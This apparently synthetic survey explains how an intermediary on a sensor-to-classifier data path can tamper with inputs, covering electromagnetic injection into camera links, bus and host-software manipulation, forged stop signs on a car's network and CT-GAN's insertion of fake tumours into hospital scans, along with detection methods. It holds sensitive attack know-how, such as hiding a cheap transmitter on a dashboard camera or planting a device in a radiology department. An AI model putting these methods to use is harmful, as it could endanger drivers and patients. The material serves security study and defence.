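# Tampering with data in transit to a classifier

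## The data path to a classifier and what an intermediary can do

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes, like "stop sign", "pedestrian" or "faulty part". Cars, factories and hospitals feed classifiers data from cameras, scanners and other sensors, and people or machines then act on the labels. The data path is the chain of wires, chips, drivers and networks that a measurement passes through from the sensor to the model's input. An intermediary is someone who can read, change, delay or replace data at a point on this path. An attacker in this position, whom security researchers usually call a "man in the middle", can change what the model receives without altering the scene or the model.

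*Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a factory where cameras send pictures to a classifier that looks for security problems and faulty products. Someone who controls the link between them could let faulty goods through without going near the goods or the classifier. Simpler sensors have the same weakness. *SentryBus* (More, Batista and colleagues, 2026) notes that a forged pulse reading can be passed on as ordinary patient data, and that an altered motion reading can distort a drone's estimate of its own position. The software may be uncompromised and the network message correctly formatted, because the tampering happened earlier.

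### One frame from light to label

A camera frame begins as light on an image sensor, a grid of photodiodes that turn light into numbers. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji et al., 2023) describes the steps that follow. Each photodiode sits behind a colour filter and measures only one colour. In the most common layout, the Bayer pattern, rows of blue and green filters alternate with rows of green and red. At this point the frame is a grid of single-colour values that a person could not view as a picture.

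The sensor sends these values row by row over a short link to an image processor. Most current cameras use the MIPI CSI-2 standard for this link, with up to four data lanes and a shared clock. The processor then estimates the two missing colours at every pixel from the neighbouring pixels (demosaicing), corrects the colour balance, and may reduce noise and compress the result. On the Raspberry Pi computer that Jiang and colleagues examined, a receiver writes the incoming rows into a memory buffer. When the end-of-frame signal arrives, the image processor works on whatever the buffer holds.

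Many systems then send the frame across a network. Some cameras transmit the raw grid and leave the colour processing to the receiving computer. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, worked with a test car whose front camera sent raw frames over Ethernet. One frame measured 1936 by 1216 pixels at one byte each, or about 2.35 million bytes. The camera split it into 263 packets, each carrying between four and five rows on average. It also sent a leading packet with the dimensions and a timestamp, and a trailing packet to mark the end. The receiver used the frame and packet numbers to reassemble the frame.

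Decoding, cropping and resizing come last. *GhostImage* (2020) treats as typical a system in which a detector finds and crops the objects in a picture and a neural network classifies each crop. Such a network usually takes inputs of one fixed size, so software has to resize each crop to fit. Wang and colleagues' experiments use colour-image classifiers that accept 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, and the label depends only on these 3,072 numbers.

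Data from a pulse or motion sensor takes a shorter path, from the sensor over a bus to host memory and then to the application. More and colleagues note that one common optical sensor stores up to 32 samples until the processor reads them. Measurement, reading and use can therefore happen at different times even when nobody has interfered, so a late value does not by itself prove tampering.

An intermediary could sit at any of these handovers. A change on the sensor link still has to pass through demosaicing, colour correction and resizing, each of which may weaken or distort it, while a change made in host memory just before the data reaches the model avoids all three. The later steps can also amplify a disturbance. Jiang and colleagues found that when a single row goes missing, the processor does not detect the loss and decodes the rows below it with the wrong colours.

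### Adversarial examples, access and shadow models

Let f be the classifier, x an input and f(x) the label that f gives it. An adversarial example is an altered input x' that meets two conditions:

f(x') ≠ f(x), subject to ‖x' − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The first condition requires the label to change, and the second requires the input to change very little. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the alteration. With p = 2 it is the straight-line distance, calculated over all pixel values together; with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the upper limit on that size. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, used the p = ∞ norm on pixel values from 0 to 255. They tried budgets from 2 to 128 and then kept to 16 or less, because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them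 at all.

Ordinary noise of the same size, or much larger, causes far fewer errors. What makes the alteration harmful is its direction. An attacker with white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's parameters, can calculate that direction. The quickest method in Kurakin and colleagues' comparison is a single formula:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

Here J measures the model's error on the correct class y, and the gradient ∇ₓ J shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase that error. The attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. On 50,000 ImageNet images, this halved the share that Google's Inception v3 classifier labelled correctly, even at the smallest ε.

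An attacker with black-box access knows only the inputs and perhaps the outputs, so cannot calculate a gradient. The attacker can instead query the model many times and work out from the outputs which changes help, or train a shadow model, which is a copy or imitation of the victim model, and prepare the attack against that. The second method relies on transfer, meaning that an adversarial example made for one model often also works on another, even one with different layers. Transfer can fail, and an attacker who cannot see the victim's outputs cannot check whether it has worked. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes all of this as "evasion attacks" and treats white-box access, black-box access and transfer as separate topics within that category.

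### The intermediary's problem

Wang and colleagues define the intermediary's task as finding a transformation g, placed between the input and the model, such that

f(g(x)) ≠ f(x).

An adversarial example, as defined earlier, is a single altered input, whereas the transformation g is a rule for altering inputs that have not arrived yet. The attacker sets the rule's parameters in advance, and g then alters each input as it comes through. In Wang and colleagues' attack, g is a decoder that they trained to rebuild images so that the classifier mislabels them.

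This definition sets no budget for how much g may change x, so a g that discards x and returns a different picture also qualifies. A budget is needed only when the attacker wants to escape notice. The definition also compares the new label with the old label, not the true one, so correcting a wrong answer would count as a success. Wang and colleagues avoided this by testing only on images that the classifier already labelled correctly. Finally, g as written takes one input at a time. For a video stream it also needs a memory, because repeating an old frame means using data that passed earlier.

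Kurakin and colleagues observed that all earlier work on adversarial examples for neural networks assumed an attacker who feeds data directly into the model. They thought this reasonable for spam filters and malware detectors, where everything happens inside a computer, but not for robots or surveillance cameras, where the attacker cannot set individual pixels. They therefore printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone, and measured the "destruction rate", the share of adversarial images that the model classified correctly again afterward. An intermediary who controls the data after the sensor can set any value to any number, and the changes don't have to survive being photographed. This is in effect the attacker whom the earlier papers assumed, so their results are relevant to camera systems wherever an intermediary can get onto the data path.

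Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, make the same case for attacking from an intermediary position, and built hardware that sits between a USB camera and an object detector. They note that printed attacks are sensitive to distance and angle. In one earlier experiment, a vehicle misread altered traffic signs only within half a metre of the camera and from particular angles. Changing a printed object also means printing it again. An intermediary has neither problem, and because every input passes through it, the attacker can also choose when to act.

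An intermediary often lacks the model's outputs and the unlimited tries that laboratory attackers typically have, because the label goes on to a brake controller or a server and never comes back along the path. However, an intermediary who relays requests to an online model and carries the replies back can see the outputs. Wang and colleagues add that repeated queries might alert the victim's defences, and that a perturbation computed for one image cannot simply be reused on the next.

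An intermediary that alters live video also has little time to do it, because a camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each. On Wang and colleagues' server, a well-known optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner took about 58 seconds to produce one adversarial image of 32 by 32 pixels. That is more than a thousand times too long, although faster hardware would narrow the gap. When Peri and Wool test defences, they assume an attacker who controls the video but not the commands that the computer sends to the camera. They also assume an even tighter time limit. Their attacker cannot hold back the current frame, edit it and send it on in time, and can only edit a copy of the previous frame and insert parts of it into the current one. A realistic intermediary therefore prepares in advance, with a ready-made picture, a trained generator, or a universal perturbation,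 which is one fixed pattern that causes misclassification when added to most inputs.

### How this differs from other attacks

The most familiar alternative is to change the scene, for example by putting stickers on a road sign or holding a printed picture up to a camera. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) instead designed a mostly transparent sticker for the lens, with small dots that altered every image in the same way. They report that it made classifiers give the attacker's chosen wrong label 49.6% of the time. But a dot on a lens produces only a blurry patch, which rules out the fine patterns that most digital attacks rely on. The attackers in *GhostImage* use light from further away and have no access to the camera's hardware, its firmware or the images it captures. In all these cases the sensor accurately records what reaches it, but the data are already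 misleading when they leave the sensor, so protecting them afterwards cannot help.

Interference with the cable is a borderline case. Jiang and colleagues disturbed camera links with electromagnetic signals from up to 30 centimetres away. The attack acts on the data path, but the attacker cannot read the images and can corrupt them only coarsely, so is not quite an intermediary.

Poisoning alters training examples so that the developer ends up with a faulty f. An intermediary acts later, when f is in use, and does not change it. An attacker can also falsify the answer without touching the input or the model. Wang and colleagues consider this for a cloud service, where malware on the customer's machine could invent replies locally. They judge it easy to detect because anyone monitoring the machine's network traffic would notice. If the malware alters the image instead, the machine still sends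 a normal request and receives a genuine reply.

### Three kinds of change

What an intermediary does to the data falls into three broad kinds.

- **Replay or replacement** exchanges the whole input. Replay means sending genuine data recorded earlier as if it were current; a replacement can come from anywhere.
- **Inserted content** changes part of the input and leaves the rest genuine. Peri and Wool placed stop signs and red lights into road video this way, in some cases by altering less than a tenth of the frame.
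- **A small perturbation** alters many values slightly, x' = x + δ, where the change δ stays within a budget.

Injection is a wider term for putting data that the sensor never produced into the path. It covers inserted signs and foreign pictures but not replay, since the sensor did once produce the replayed frames.

With the first two kinds of tampering, the classifier usually makes no mistake. For example, it receives a picture of a stop sign and answers "stop sign". Training it to resist adversarial examples would not help, because the problem is where the picture came from. With a small perturbation, however, the classifier misidentifies an image that a person would still name correctly.

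Some other lists include more attacks. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for writers of internet standards, treats deletion as a separate attack from replay, insertion and modification, and the list by More and colleagues includes delay and removal of the sensor. Missing data can blind a system, but they produce a wrong label mainly when the software keeps using the last value it received, which has much the same effect as a replay.

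### Encryption, authentication, freshness and distribution shift

The first three of these are separate protections, though people often treat them as one. Encryption hides the content from anyone without the key, but by itself it does not show who sent the data or whether they arrived unchanged. With some ciphers, an attacker can flip chosen bits without being able to read them. Encryption also protects data only between the two ends of the encrypted connection. Wang and colleagues' intermediary alters the image on the customer's machine, before it enters the encrypted connection to a cloud service.

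Authentication lets the receiver check that data came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody changed it on the way. The sender attaches a short tag, either a message authentication code or a digital signature. Authentication alone does not keep the content secret.

Freshness means that the data are current. Yesterday's frame still has a valid tag today, so the receiver also needs something that changes each time, such as a counter, a trusted timestamp or a random challenge. The counter needs authentication too. The video protocol in Peri and Wool's car numbers its frames, but the standard does not require receivers to check that the numbers increase, and without a tag an intermediary could write the next number.

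Distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the data a model now receives and those of its reference data, such as average brightness or how often each class appears. Tampering can cause a shift, but so can nightfall or a new camera. Some tampering, such as replaying ordinary frames, may cause no shift.

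## Tampering inside the device: sensor wiring, buses and host software

The first part of the data path, inside the device, includes the wiring from the sensor to a processor, plus the software and chips that pass the data to the model. Ordinary sensors send their readings without authentication, so the processor accepts whatever arrives in the expected format. An attacker does not always need to open the case, because a cable also acts as an antenna and can pick up signals transmitted from outside.

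### Interference with the camera link

GlitchHiker, the attack by Jiang and colleagues, aims a radio signal at the short link between an image sensor and its processor. The link sends each bit as a voltage difference between two wires, so interference that affects both equally cancels out. It also carries a checksum, a number calculated from the data that lets the receiver detect accidental errors. Measurements during the attack showed that the interference affected the two wires unequally, so some of it remained in the signal.

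The receiver on the Raspberry Pi detected the damaged rows by their checksums and discarded them, but it wrote the next good row in the gap, so every later row moved up by one. This misaligned the colour pattern and turned the rest of the picture purple. Losing a second row restored the alignment, which left a coloured band across the image. The frame also had too few rows, and because the receiver does not clear its memory buffer between frames, the bottom rows still held part of the previous picture.

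The researchers could choose the position, width and number of the bands by timing the signal to the frame, but they could not draw a picture. All eight cameras they tested were vulnerable, including two dashboard cameras and a phone. The maximum distance ranged from 15 millimetres for an access-control camera to 82 millimetres for a Raspberry Pi. In a test on a Raspberry Pi camera module without a sealed case, a directional antenna extended the range to more than 30 centimetres.

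To measure the effect on object detectors, Jiang and colleagues displayed 100 road pictures on a monitor and filmed them with three of the cameras. They counted an attack as successful if at least one object disappeared, appeared or changed class. This is a generous measure, because a busy street has many objects and the attacker did not have to pick one in advance. Average success ranged from 82.7% against the detector YOLO v3 to 98.5% against Faster R-CNN. Hiding an object worked in 77.2% of attempts and changing its class in 27.8%. In a similar test with two face detectors, the averages were 80.4% and 76.3%.

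Attacking a chosen object is harder. The researchers simulated bands on recorded pictures, searched for the most effective positions, and then reproduced them with real signals. In their examples, the software misses a truck and mistakes a traffic light for a stop sign, but they give no success rate. They also found that small colour differences between the simulation and the camera could change the result. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) also uses simulated bands, and adjusts their position and width to confuse software that follows objects from frame to frame. Such simulations show how sensitive the software is to the bands, but not how precisely a transmitter could place them.

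Range is the main practical limit, so Jiang and colleagues built a battery-powered transmitter, under 15 centimetres long and costing less than $40, and stuck it to the back of a car's dashboard camera. It hid, created and altered objects. Someone alone with the car for a few minutes, for instance at a car wash, could install one.

### Interference before the image becomes digital

A checksum protects an image only after the sensor has calculated it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, produced translucent red, green and blue bands in images without losing any data. They think the signal changed the pixel voltages before the sensor converted them to numbers, but have not established the mechanism. If they are right, the sensor calculated the checksum from values that were already wrong, so the receiver could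 not have detected the error by verifying the checksum.

Their antenna was about 5 centimetres from the cable, with a 3-watt amplifier. They tested six object detectors on 93 street scenes. Recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, fell from 0.719 to 0.513 for one version of YOLO but only from 0.742 to 0.735 for Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN had been the most vulnerable in the GlitchHiker tests. The two studies used different measures, but the contrast suggests that a detector's resistance to one kind of interference is a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

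CCD sensors, an older type, give an attacker much finer control. A CCD sends the charge from its pixels one after another through a long analog circuit, so an attacker who varies the signal in step with this sequence can brighten or darken chosen pixels. In *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added grey and coloured images to the pictures from 15 commercial CCD cameras in normal light. Computer vision systems then detected road objects, forest fires and signs of cancer that were not there. Most consumer cameras use CMOS sensors instead, but CCDs remain common in medicine and industrial inspection.

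An attacker can also read a camera link from a distance. *EM Eye*, by Long, Jiang and colleagues, reconstructed image streams from the link's unintended radio emissions. GlitchHiker uses such emissions too, but only to time its pulses.

Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed more than 80 publications on deliberate electromagnetic interference and found far more attacks than analyses of defences. They also found that devices remain vulnerable even though regulations require most electronics to be designed and tested for electromagnetic compatibility.

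One recent defence uses pixels that never receive light. Many sensors have a strip of these at the edge, which the camera uses to set its black level. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, reasoned that a bright value there cannot come from the scene. Let n be the normal noise in such a pixel and δ the amount that an attack adds. The system raises an alarm when n + δ exceeds a threshold θ. An attack that disturbs r rows escapes notice with probability

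(N(θ − δ))ʳ,

where N(x) is the probability that the noise is no greater than x. This shrinks quickly as r grows, provided that the noise in different rows is roughly independent.

The method scored 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, it flagged 2.5% of clean frames and missed 2.5% of attacked ones. At 30 frames a second, this would cause a false alarm about every 1.3 seconds, so a real system would need a higher threshold or would have to wait for several suspicious frames in a row before alerting. When the antenna was 20 centimetres away, the attack had no visible effect on the image and left no trace in the dark pixels. Most commercial sensors do not give users access to these shielded pixels, so the researchers covered ordinary pixels with opaque material instead. The method would miss a device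 on the cable that rewrote the picture and passed the dark pixels on unchanged.

### Where tampering shows on a sensor bus

Pulse and motion sensors often use I²C, a simple two-wire bus on which the host processor starts every transfer and the sensor only replies. More and colleagues point out that a sensor of this kind cannot delay, reorder or replay its own traffic. If that happens, another device or the host must be responsible. They designed SentryBus, a bus monitor with a test bench, to find out where each kind of tampering leaves evidence. They distinguish five positions for an attacker:

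- An inline device between sensor and host can change, replace, replay, delay or withhold the sensor's replies.
- An inline device that alters commands can change the sampling rate, or the place in the sensor's buffer from which the host reads.
- A second controller on the same wires can send its own commands or block the bus. It cannot reliably replace a reply, because the real sensor is transmitting on the same wires.
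- A replacement sensor answers at the original's address.
- A compromised host can change the sensor's settings, or alter readings in its own memory.

They also define four vantage points. With an inline device in place, there are two separate stretches of bus, one facing the sensor and one facing the host. The third vantage point is host memory, and the fourth is telemetry, the readings that the application sends onward. For each attack a, they plan to record

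O(a) = ⟨o_S, o_H, o_M, o_T⟩,

where the four entries show whether evidence appears on the sensor-facing bus, on the host-facing bus, in memory and in telemetry, and how early. The SentryBus detector reads only the host-facing bus, because that is where a practical monitor would sit. The other three serve to check its results.

More and colleagues list seven kinds of manipulation. They use "injection" more narrowly than usual, to mean a forged transfer that carries values copied from earlier clean data.

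| Manipulation | What the attacker does | Where evidence should first appear |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Adds a forged transfer | Host-facing bus |
| Modification | Changes the data but keeps the address and length | Host-facing bus or host memory |
| Replay | Repeats a recorded sequence | Depends on timing; possibly nowhere on the bus |
| Timing and availability | Delays, suppresses or withholds transfers | Host-facing bus |
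| Configuration and buffer state | Changes the sensor's mode, rate or buffer position | Sensor-facing bus; possibly not on the host-facing bus |
| Removal | Disconnects the sensor | Host-facing bus |
| Substitution | Puts another device at the sensor's address | Possibly at none of the four |

These are predictions. More and colleagues had not run any attack trials and claim no detection rate. They also had not yet built the equipment to observe host memory.

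Whether a bus monitor can detect tampering should depend on where and when the data is changed. If an inline device changes a command that sets the sampling rate, the host-facing bus carries the correct command and the sensor-facing bus carries the altered one, so a monitor beside the host can detect only later effects, such as repeated readings. If the device changes a reply, the altered value does cross the host-facing bus, but the monitor has no original to compare it with and can only check whether the value or its timing looks unusual. A change in host memory happens after the transfer, so neither bus carries any sign of it. A well-timed replay sends genuine values at the normal times, so only host memory or the meaning of the readings might reveal it.

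The detector combines fixed rules with a statistical score. The rules come from the sensor's documentation and cover things like valid addresses and transfer lengths. The score averages six measures of how far a short stretch of traffic departs from clean traffic: timing, order of operations, transfer length, addresses, buffer state, and the changes from one reading to the next. The researchers set the alarm threshold using only clean recordings.

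On a test bench, they connected a pulse sensor to a host that read it 50 times a second, and compared 497 readings taken directly with 497 taken through a harmless inline device. The device raised the median time per reading from 935.4 to 943.3 microseconds (0.842%). The interval between readings stayed at 20.001 milliseconds, and average values on the two sides of the device agreed to within one unit. An inline attacker could therefore keep to the host's normal schedule. But the duration of direct readings varied by only about 0.05 microseconds, so the added delay of nearly 8 microseconds stood out clearly on this bench. The detector's timing measures still showed no difference, which suggests that they were too coarse.

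A second test recorded telemetry for 6,304 seconds without attacks, restarts or backward jumps in the clock. More and colleagues conclude that a healthy host keeps to its schedule, so long-term drift would not explain a timing change on the bus. They report a steady 50 lines of data a second, but their total of 295,060 lines averages about 47 a second, and they do not explain the difference.

The third result was negative. The detector flagged all 16 stretches of traffic in the harmless inline recording when the researchers compared it with a clean baseline from another session. The lighting at the sensor caused these false alarms because it affected how readings changed from one to the next. In one session 0.3% of consecutive values were identical, and in the other 28.3%. These data-transition features do not transfer between sessions, so each attack trial needs a clean baseline from its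 own session. This would be awkward in the field, because the baseline for normal traffic would include the effects of any attacker already in place when it was recorded.

### Malicious extensions in the host software

Once data reach the host, software called a runtime runs the model on them. Runtimes usually accept third-party extensions so that they can support many kinds of chip. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension that reads and changes tensors, the arrays of numbers in which a runtime holds inputs, intermediate results and model parameters. The extension examines the tensors at each step and changes them only when it detects what it was built to look for. An attacker could deliver it as a free package advertised as making models run faster.

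What such an extension can access depends on the runtime. In ONNX Runtime's training mode, it can read and write the model's parameters and gradients. In TensorRT, it receives only the tensors that the runtime passes to it. A malicious extension therefore does not necessarily have access to the model's input image.

Common security checks can miss the extension. A package signature shows that nobody has altered the package since publication, but not what it will do to tensors. Dataset audits cover the training data and model audits cover the finished model, but the extension acts between the two. Five malware scanners did not flag it, which Rahaman and colleagues attribute to public detection rules that do not yet cover such extensions. Network monitoring would not detect it either, because it opens no network connections.

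The main experiments concern training. In one, the extension magnified the effect of a single poisoned image until the resulting backdoor worked more than 97% of the time. The attack on data in use alters logits, the raw scores from which a classifier chooses its label. It does this after the model has processed a genuine input, so no check on the input could find it. The work is strong evidence that an extension can occupy this position, but it does not measure how often one could mislead a classifier by changing its input.

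### A perturbation added inside the accelerator

Many devices run neural networks on an accelerator, a chip that performs large numbers of multiplications at once. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) simulates an attack on such a device, assuming that the camera is secure and the image has already passed any checks. Malware then combines the image with a universal perturbation that the attacker computed beforehand from sample images.

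Adding the pattern on the main processor would take about 150,000 additions for each image, and the researchers worried that this might attract attention. They relied instead on a property of convolution, the operation in the first layer of most image classifiers. For a filter F, an image I and a noise pattern n,

F * (I + n) = F * I + F * n.

The accelerator can therefore process the image and the pattern side by side and add the results. The first layer produces the same output as for an altered image, but the altered image never exists in memory for a check to inspect. The attack doubles the multiplications in that layer. Sadi and colleagues argue that nobody would notice the extra work, because accelerators skip zeros and so the amount of work already varies from image to image.

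A single pattern, limited to 5% of the images' maximum value, changed the label for 84.2% to 90.8% of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, depending on which of four classifiers was used. In these tests, ordinary software added the pattern to the pictures. The hardware simulation showed only that an accelerator could run the calculation, and nobody tested it on a working device.

The attack also needs malware with administrator rights. Such malware could replace the label directly, but the perturbation makes the wrong label look like an ordinary mistake by the model. The attack requires altered program code, which attestation of the host software might reveal.

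### Where a check has to sit

Let d₀ be the sensor's measurement, dₙ the input that reaches the model, and d₁, d₂ and so on the versions in between. A check at point k examines dₖ. If an attacker changes the data after that point, dₖ is unaffected, and even a perfect check gives the same result as it would without the attack. A check can therefore detect only tampering that happens before it, unless later tampering has side effects such as extra processing time. This is why an image check on the host cannot find a perturbation that enters at the accelerator.

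Commands travel from the host to the sensor, in the opposite direction to sensor data, so a monitor on the host-facing bus examines them before an inline device alters them.

Another limit of checksums and authentication tags is that they cover data only between calculation and verification. To cover most of the path, the sensor should create the tag as early as possible, and the host should verify it immediately before the data enter the model. An attacker who controls the host can still alter the data after verification or disable the check, so the security of the last stretch depends on trustworthy host software.

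A well-placed check is also of little use if the system mishandles the errors it finds. The Raspberry Pi's receiver detected the damaged rows but still passed on a frame with the wrong colours. Jiang and colleagues recommend that manufacturers follow the error-handling procedure of the MIPI Alliance, the industry body behind the camera-link standard.

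## Replaced and inserted content in camera streams and medical scans

Radio interference with a camera cable leaves coloured bands that most people would take for a fault. An attacker who can write data onto a network has much finer control, and can send the model a clean, natural-looking picture of something that was never there. The model then correctly labels what the false picture shows. Researchers have demonstrated this with a car's front camera and with hospital scans. Standards bodies have begun to write rules and tests for this kind of attack in remote identity checks, where the attacker often owns the camera.

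### A false stop sign on a car's network

The attacker in Peri and Wool's work is a thief who wants a vehicle to stop safely so they can steal it or its cargo. Modern cars filter the traffic that reaches the CAN bus, the internal network for vehicle commands, which makes it harder to send commands straight to the brakes. The thief would also have to coordinate the brakes, gears and engine in moving traffic. Driver-assistance software already handles this coordination, so the thief only has to trigger a stop.

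The attack starts from another computer on the car's Ethernet network, such as the entertainment system, which Peri and Wool assume the attacker has already broken into remotely. The attacker then redirects the traffic between the front camera and the driver-assistance computer. The camera in their test car, a Kia Niro, did not authenticate its frames, so the receiving computer could not cryptographically distinguish genuine packets from forged ones. Their tool exploits this in three ways.

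In full-frame injection, the tool pauses the camera, sends prepared frames in its place, then restarts it. This is the simplest method, but the scene changes abruptly. The computer also loses that camera's view of the road during the attack, which is a drawback for a thief who needs the car to stop safely.

In stripe injection, the camera keeps running while the tool sends forged packets that carry the current frame's number. If they arrive before the genuine ones, the receiver builds them into the picture as a horizontal band. Peri and Wool measured the narrowest band that stopped MobileNet, a small neural network they used to detect signs, from reliably finding the object. The band had to cover 135 of the frame's 1,216 rows for a stop sign and 65 for a red light, which took about 30 and 15 of the frame's 263 packets.

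Patch injection uses the same race between packets, but it copies the band from the previous genuine frame and pastes in only the sign. Most of the replacement pixels therefore show the real road one frame late, a delay of a tenth of a second at 10 frames a second.

| Attack | Rows replaced | What the replaced rows show |
|---|---|---|
| Full frame | All 1,216 | A prepared picture |
| Stripe | 135 for a stop sign (11%), 65 for a red light (5%) | A band from a prepared picture |
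| Patch | The same number as for a stripe | The previous frame, with a sign or light added |

Inserted content is harder to detect from a frame's overall statistics when it fills less of the frame. Peri and Wool's passive detectors did much worse at detecting patches than full frames.

MobileNet recognised the false objects in all three attacks, but it was a stand-in for a car's driving software, and no car braked. Peri and Wool estimate that a vehicle takes between 2.58 and 5.25 seconds to stop, and assume that the software must detect the sign throughout, which is 52 to 105 consecutive frames at 20 frames a second. In one full-frame demonstration, MobileNet detected the sign in two runs of about 50 frames each. A stripe or patch would have to win the race against the genuine packets in nearly every frame.

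A real sign grows and moves across the picture as the car approaches, whereas a patch pasted into one corner stays the same size unless the attacker animates it. MobileNet examined each frame separately, so this difference didn't affect the tests. Driving software that tracks objects over time might reject a sign that doesn't change this way, so the experiments are stronger evidence about the network than about the car's final decision.

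### Why other sensors may not prevent a false stop

Many cars have several cameras as well as radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Peri and Wool argue that combining these sensors' readings, known as sensor fusion, does not stop their attack even though the other sensors register no stop sign, because many vehicles follow a "safety first" principle and respond to a confident detection from even a single sensor. They cite earlier experiments by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, who tricked driver-assistance systems with images that appeared for a split second.

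A simple model shows what this principle costs. Suppose that sensor i reports a false hazard with probability pᵢ, and that the sensors err independently. If one report is enough to make the car brake, the probability of a false stop is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

An intermediary who controls the camera can set p₁ to 1, which makes the whole expression equal 1 whatever the other sensors report. If the car braked only when all the sensors agreed, the probability would be p₁p₂…pₙ, and a single unaffected sensor could prevent the false stop. But that rule would also let one faulty sensor prevent the car from braking for a real pedestrian, so designers have good reason to prefer an unnecessary stop.

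Requiring sensors to agree would not work well for traffic signals because radar and lidar cannot tell a red light from a green one. The system would need a second camera, a map of known signals or a message from the signal itself. Fusion should be more useful against deletion. If an intermediary erased a pedestrian from the camera's picture, the car could still brake because radar or lidar detected the person. Peri and Wool base their case against fusion on how designers build these systems, and their experiments used only the camera.

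### Unprotected video from a home camera

Cheap home cameras can have the same weakness as the test car. *Vulnerability Assessment and Penetration Testing on IP cameras* (Biondi, Bognanni and Bella, 2022) examined a TP-Link model that costs about €30. The camera encrypted its video when the owner watched through the manufacturer's app, but not when the owner used other video software. From another computer on the same network, the researchers intercepted the unencrypted stream and rebuilt a playable video. They did not replace any frames, so the test does not show whether a forgery would succeed.

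They also found a way to hide events without forging a picture. The camera encrypts its motion alerts, but every alert is 523 bytes long. An attacker could recognise the alerts by their size and block them, and the owner would think nothing had moved.

### How CT-GAN edits a scan

An intermediary has more time to alter a medical scan than live video, because the scan may sit on a server before a doctor opens it. Scans are also very important to treatment decisions, which doctors sometimes base on a scan alone. A CT scan is a three-dimensional image that a computer assembles from X-ray measurements. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds or removes signs of lung cancer in CT scans.

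Hospitals usually send scans to a central archive, called a PACS, and radiologists retrieve them from there. An attacker could alter a scan on the network cable, in the archive or in the program that displays it. An attacker who controlled the archive, or the cable between the scanners and the archive, could access every scan, while one who controlled a single radiologist's computer could access only some. A search for devices reachable from the Internet found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers.

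Mirsky and colleagues describe several motives for altering medical scans. Someone might add an injury to their own scan and claim on their insurance. A political opponent might make a candidate believe they have cancer, hoping the candidate will step down. A criminal might alter a few of a hospital's scans, leaving staff unsure about all the others, and demand money to reveal which ones were changed.

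CT-GAN uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. Let x be a small cube from a real scan, and let x\* be the same cube with its centre blanked out. The generator, G, fills in the centre to produce G(x\*). The discriminator receives either the pair (x\*, x) or the pair (x\*, G(x\*)) and learns to classify the centre as real or generated, while the generator learns to produce centres that the discriminator classifies as real. The GAN is "conditional" because the generator's output depends on the tissue around the gap. After training, an attacker needs only the generator.

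The training examples determine what the generator puts in the gap. Mirsky and colleagues trained one generator on cancerous nodules (small round growths) 10 to 16 millimetres across, so it fills any gap with a growth of about that size. They trained another on harmless nodules less than 3 millimetres across, so it replaces a tumour with tissue that looks healthy. The public collection of 888 scans they used contained only 169 suitable large nodules, but the researchers produced 11,323 training samples by flipping, shifting and rotating these. Each network trained for 26 hours on a single graphics card.

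The finished software edits a scan in five stages:

1. It finds a nodule to remove, or a plausible place to add one.
2. It cuts out a block around that place and rescales it to a cube of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels.
3. It blanks out the central 16 × 16 × 16 voxels, and the generator fills them in.
4. It returns the block to its original scale and adds noise to hide the blur that rescaling causes.
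5. It blends the block with the original tissue and pastes it back.

The blending in the last stage follows the formula

result = W · new + (1 − W) · old,

where the weight W lies between 0 and 1 and can differ at each voxel. It shrinks towards the edges of the block, so the new tissue fades into the old without a visible seam. It also depends on tissue density, so that mainly the relevant tissue carries over.

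A lung scan can contain more than 157 million voxels, and the edited cube makes up about 0.02% of them. The tampering software may edit several places in a scan, and each edit takes milliseconds. It also runs without supervision, which matters because many hospital archives have no direct Internet connection through which an attacker could control it.

CT-GAN does not need a copy of the screening model, its parameters or its outputs. Mirsky and colleagues call it an adversarial machine-learning attack, but it inserts content rather than relying on a small perturbation. A better screening model would therefore presumably find an added tumour more reliably.

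### A test in a working hospital

Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could reach the scans. With the hospital's permission, they waited one night until cleaners opened the doors to the radiology department. They connected a Raspberry Pi between the CT scanner's workstation and the hospital network, which took 30 seconds. They had disguised the device with a 3D-printed copy of the scanner manufacturer's logo, and they hid it under an access panel in the floor. They could control it over Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

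The researchers scanned a medical dummy and monitored the traffic on the cable. The scanner's workstation sent the images twice, once unencrypted to an internal viewing service and once to the archive over TLS, the protocol that normally encrypts web traffic. The researchers could read the TLS copy as well. Within 10 minutes, they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

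The software provider, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, said that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice". Some older hospital equipment does not support encryption. These findings describe one hospital and one provider in 2019, and a hospital that has since updated its network may be much harder to attack.

The penetration test showed that an intruder could get between a real scanner and its archive. But the diagnostic trial used edited scans from a public collection, so no doctor diagnosed a patient from a scan that the researchers had altered on the hospital's network.

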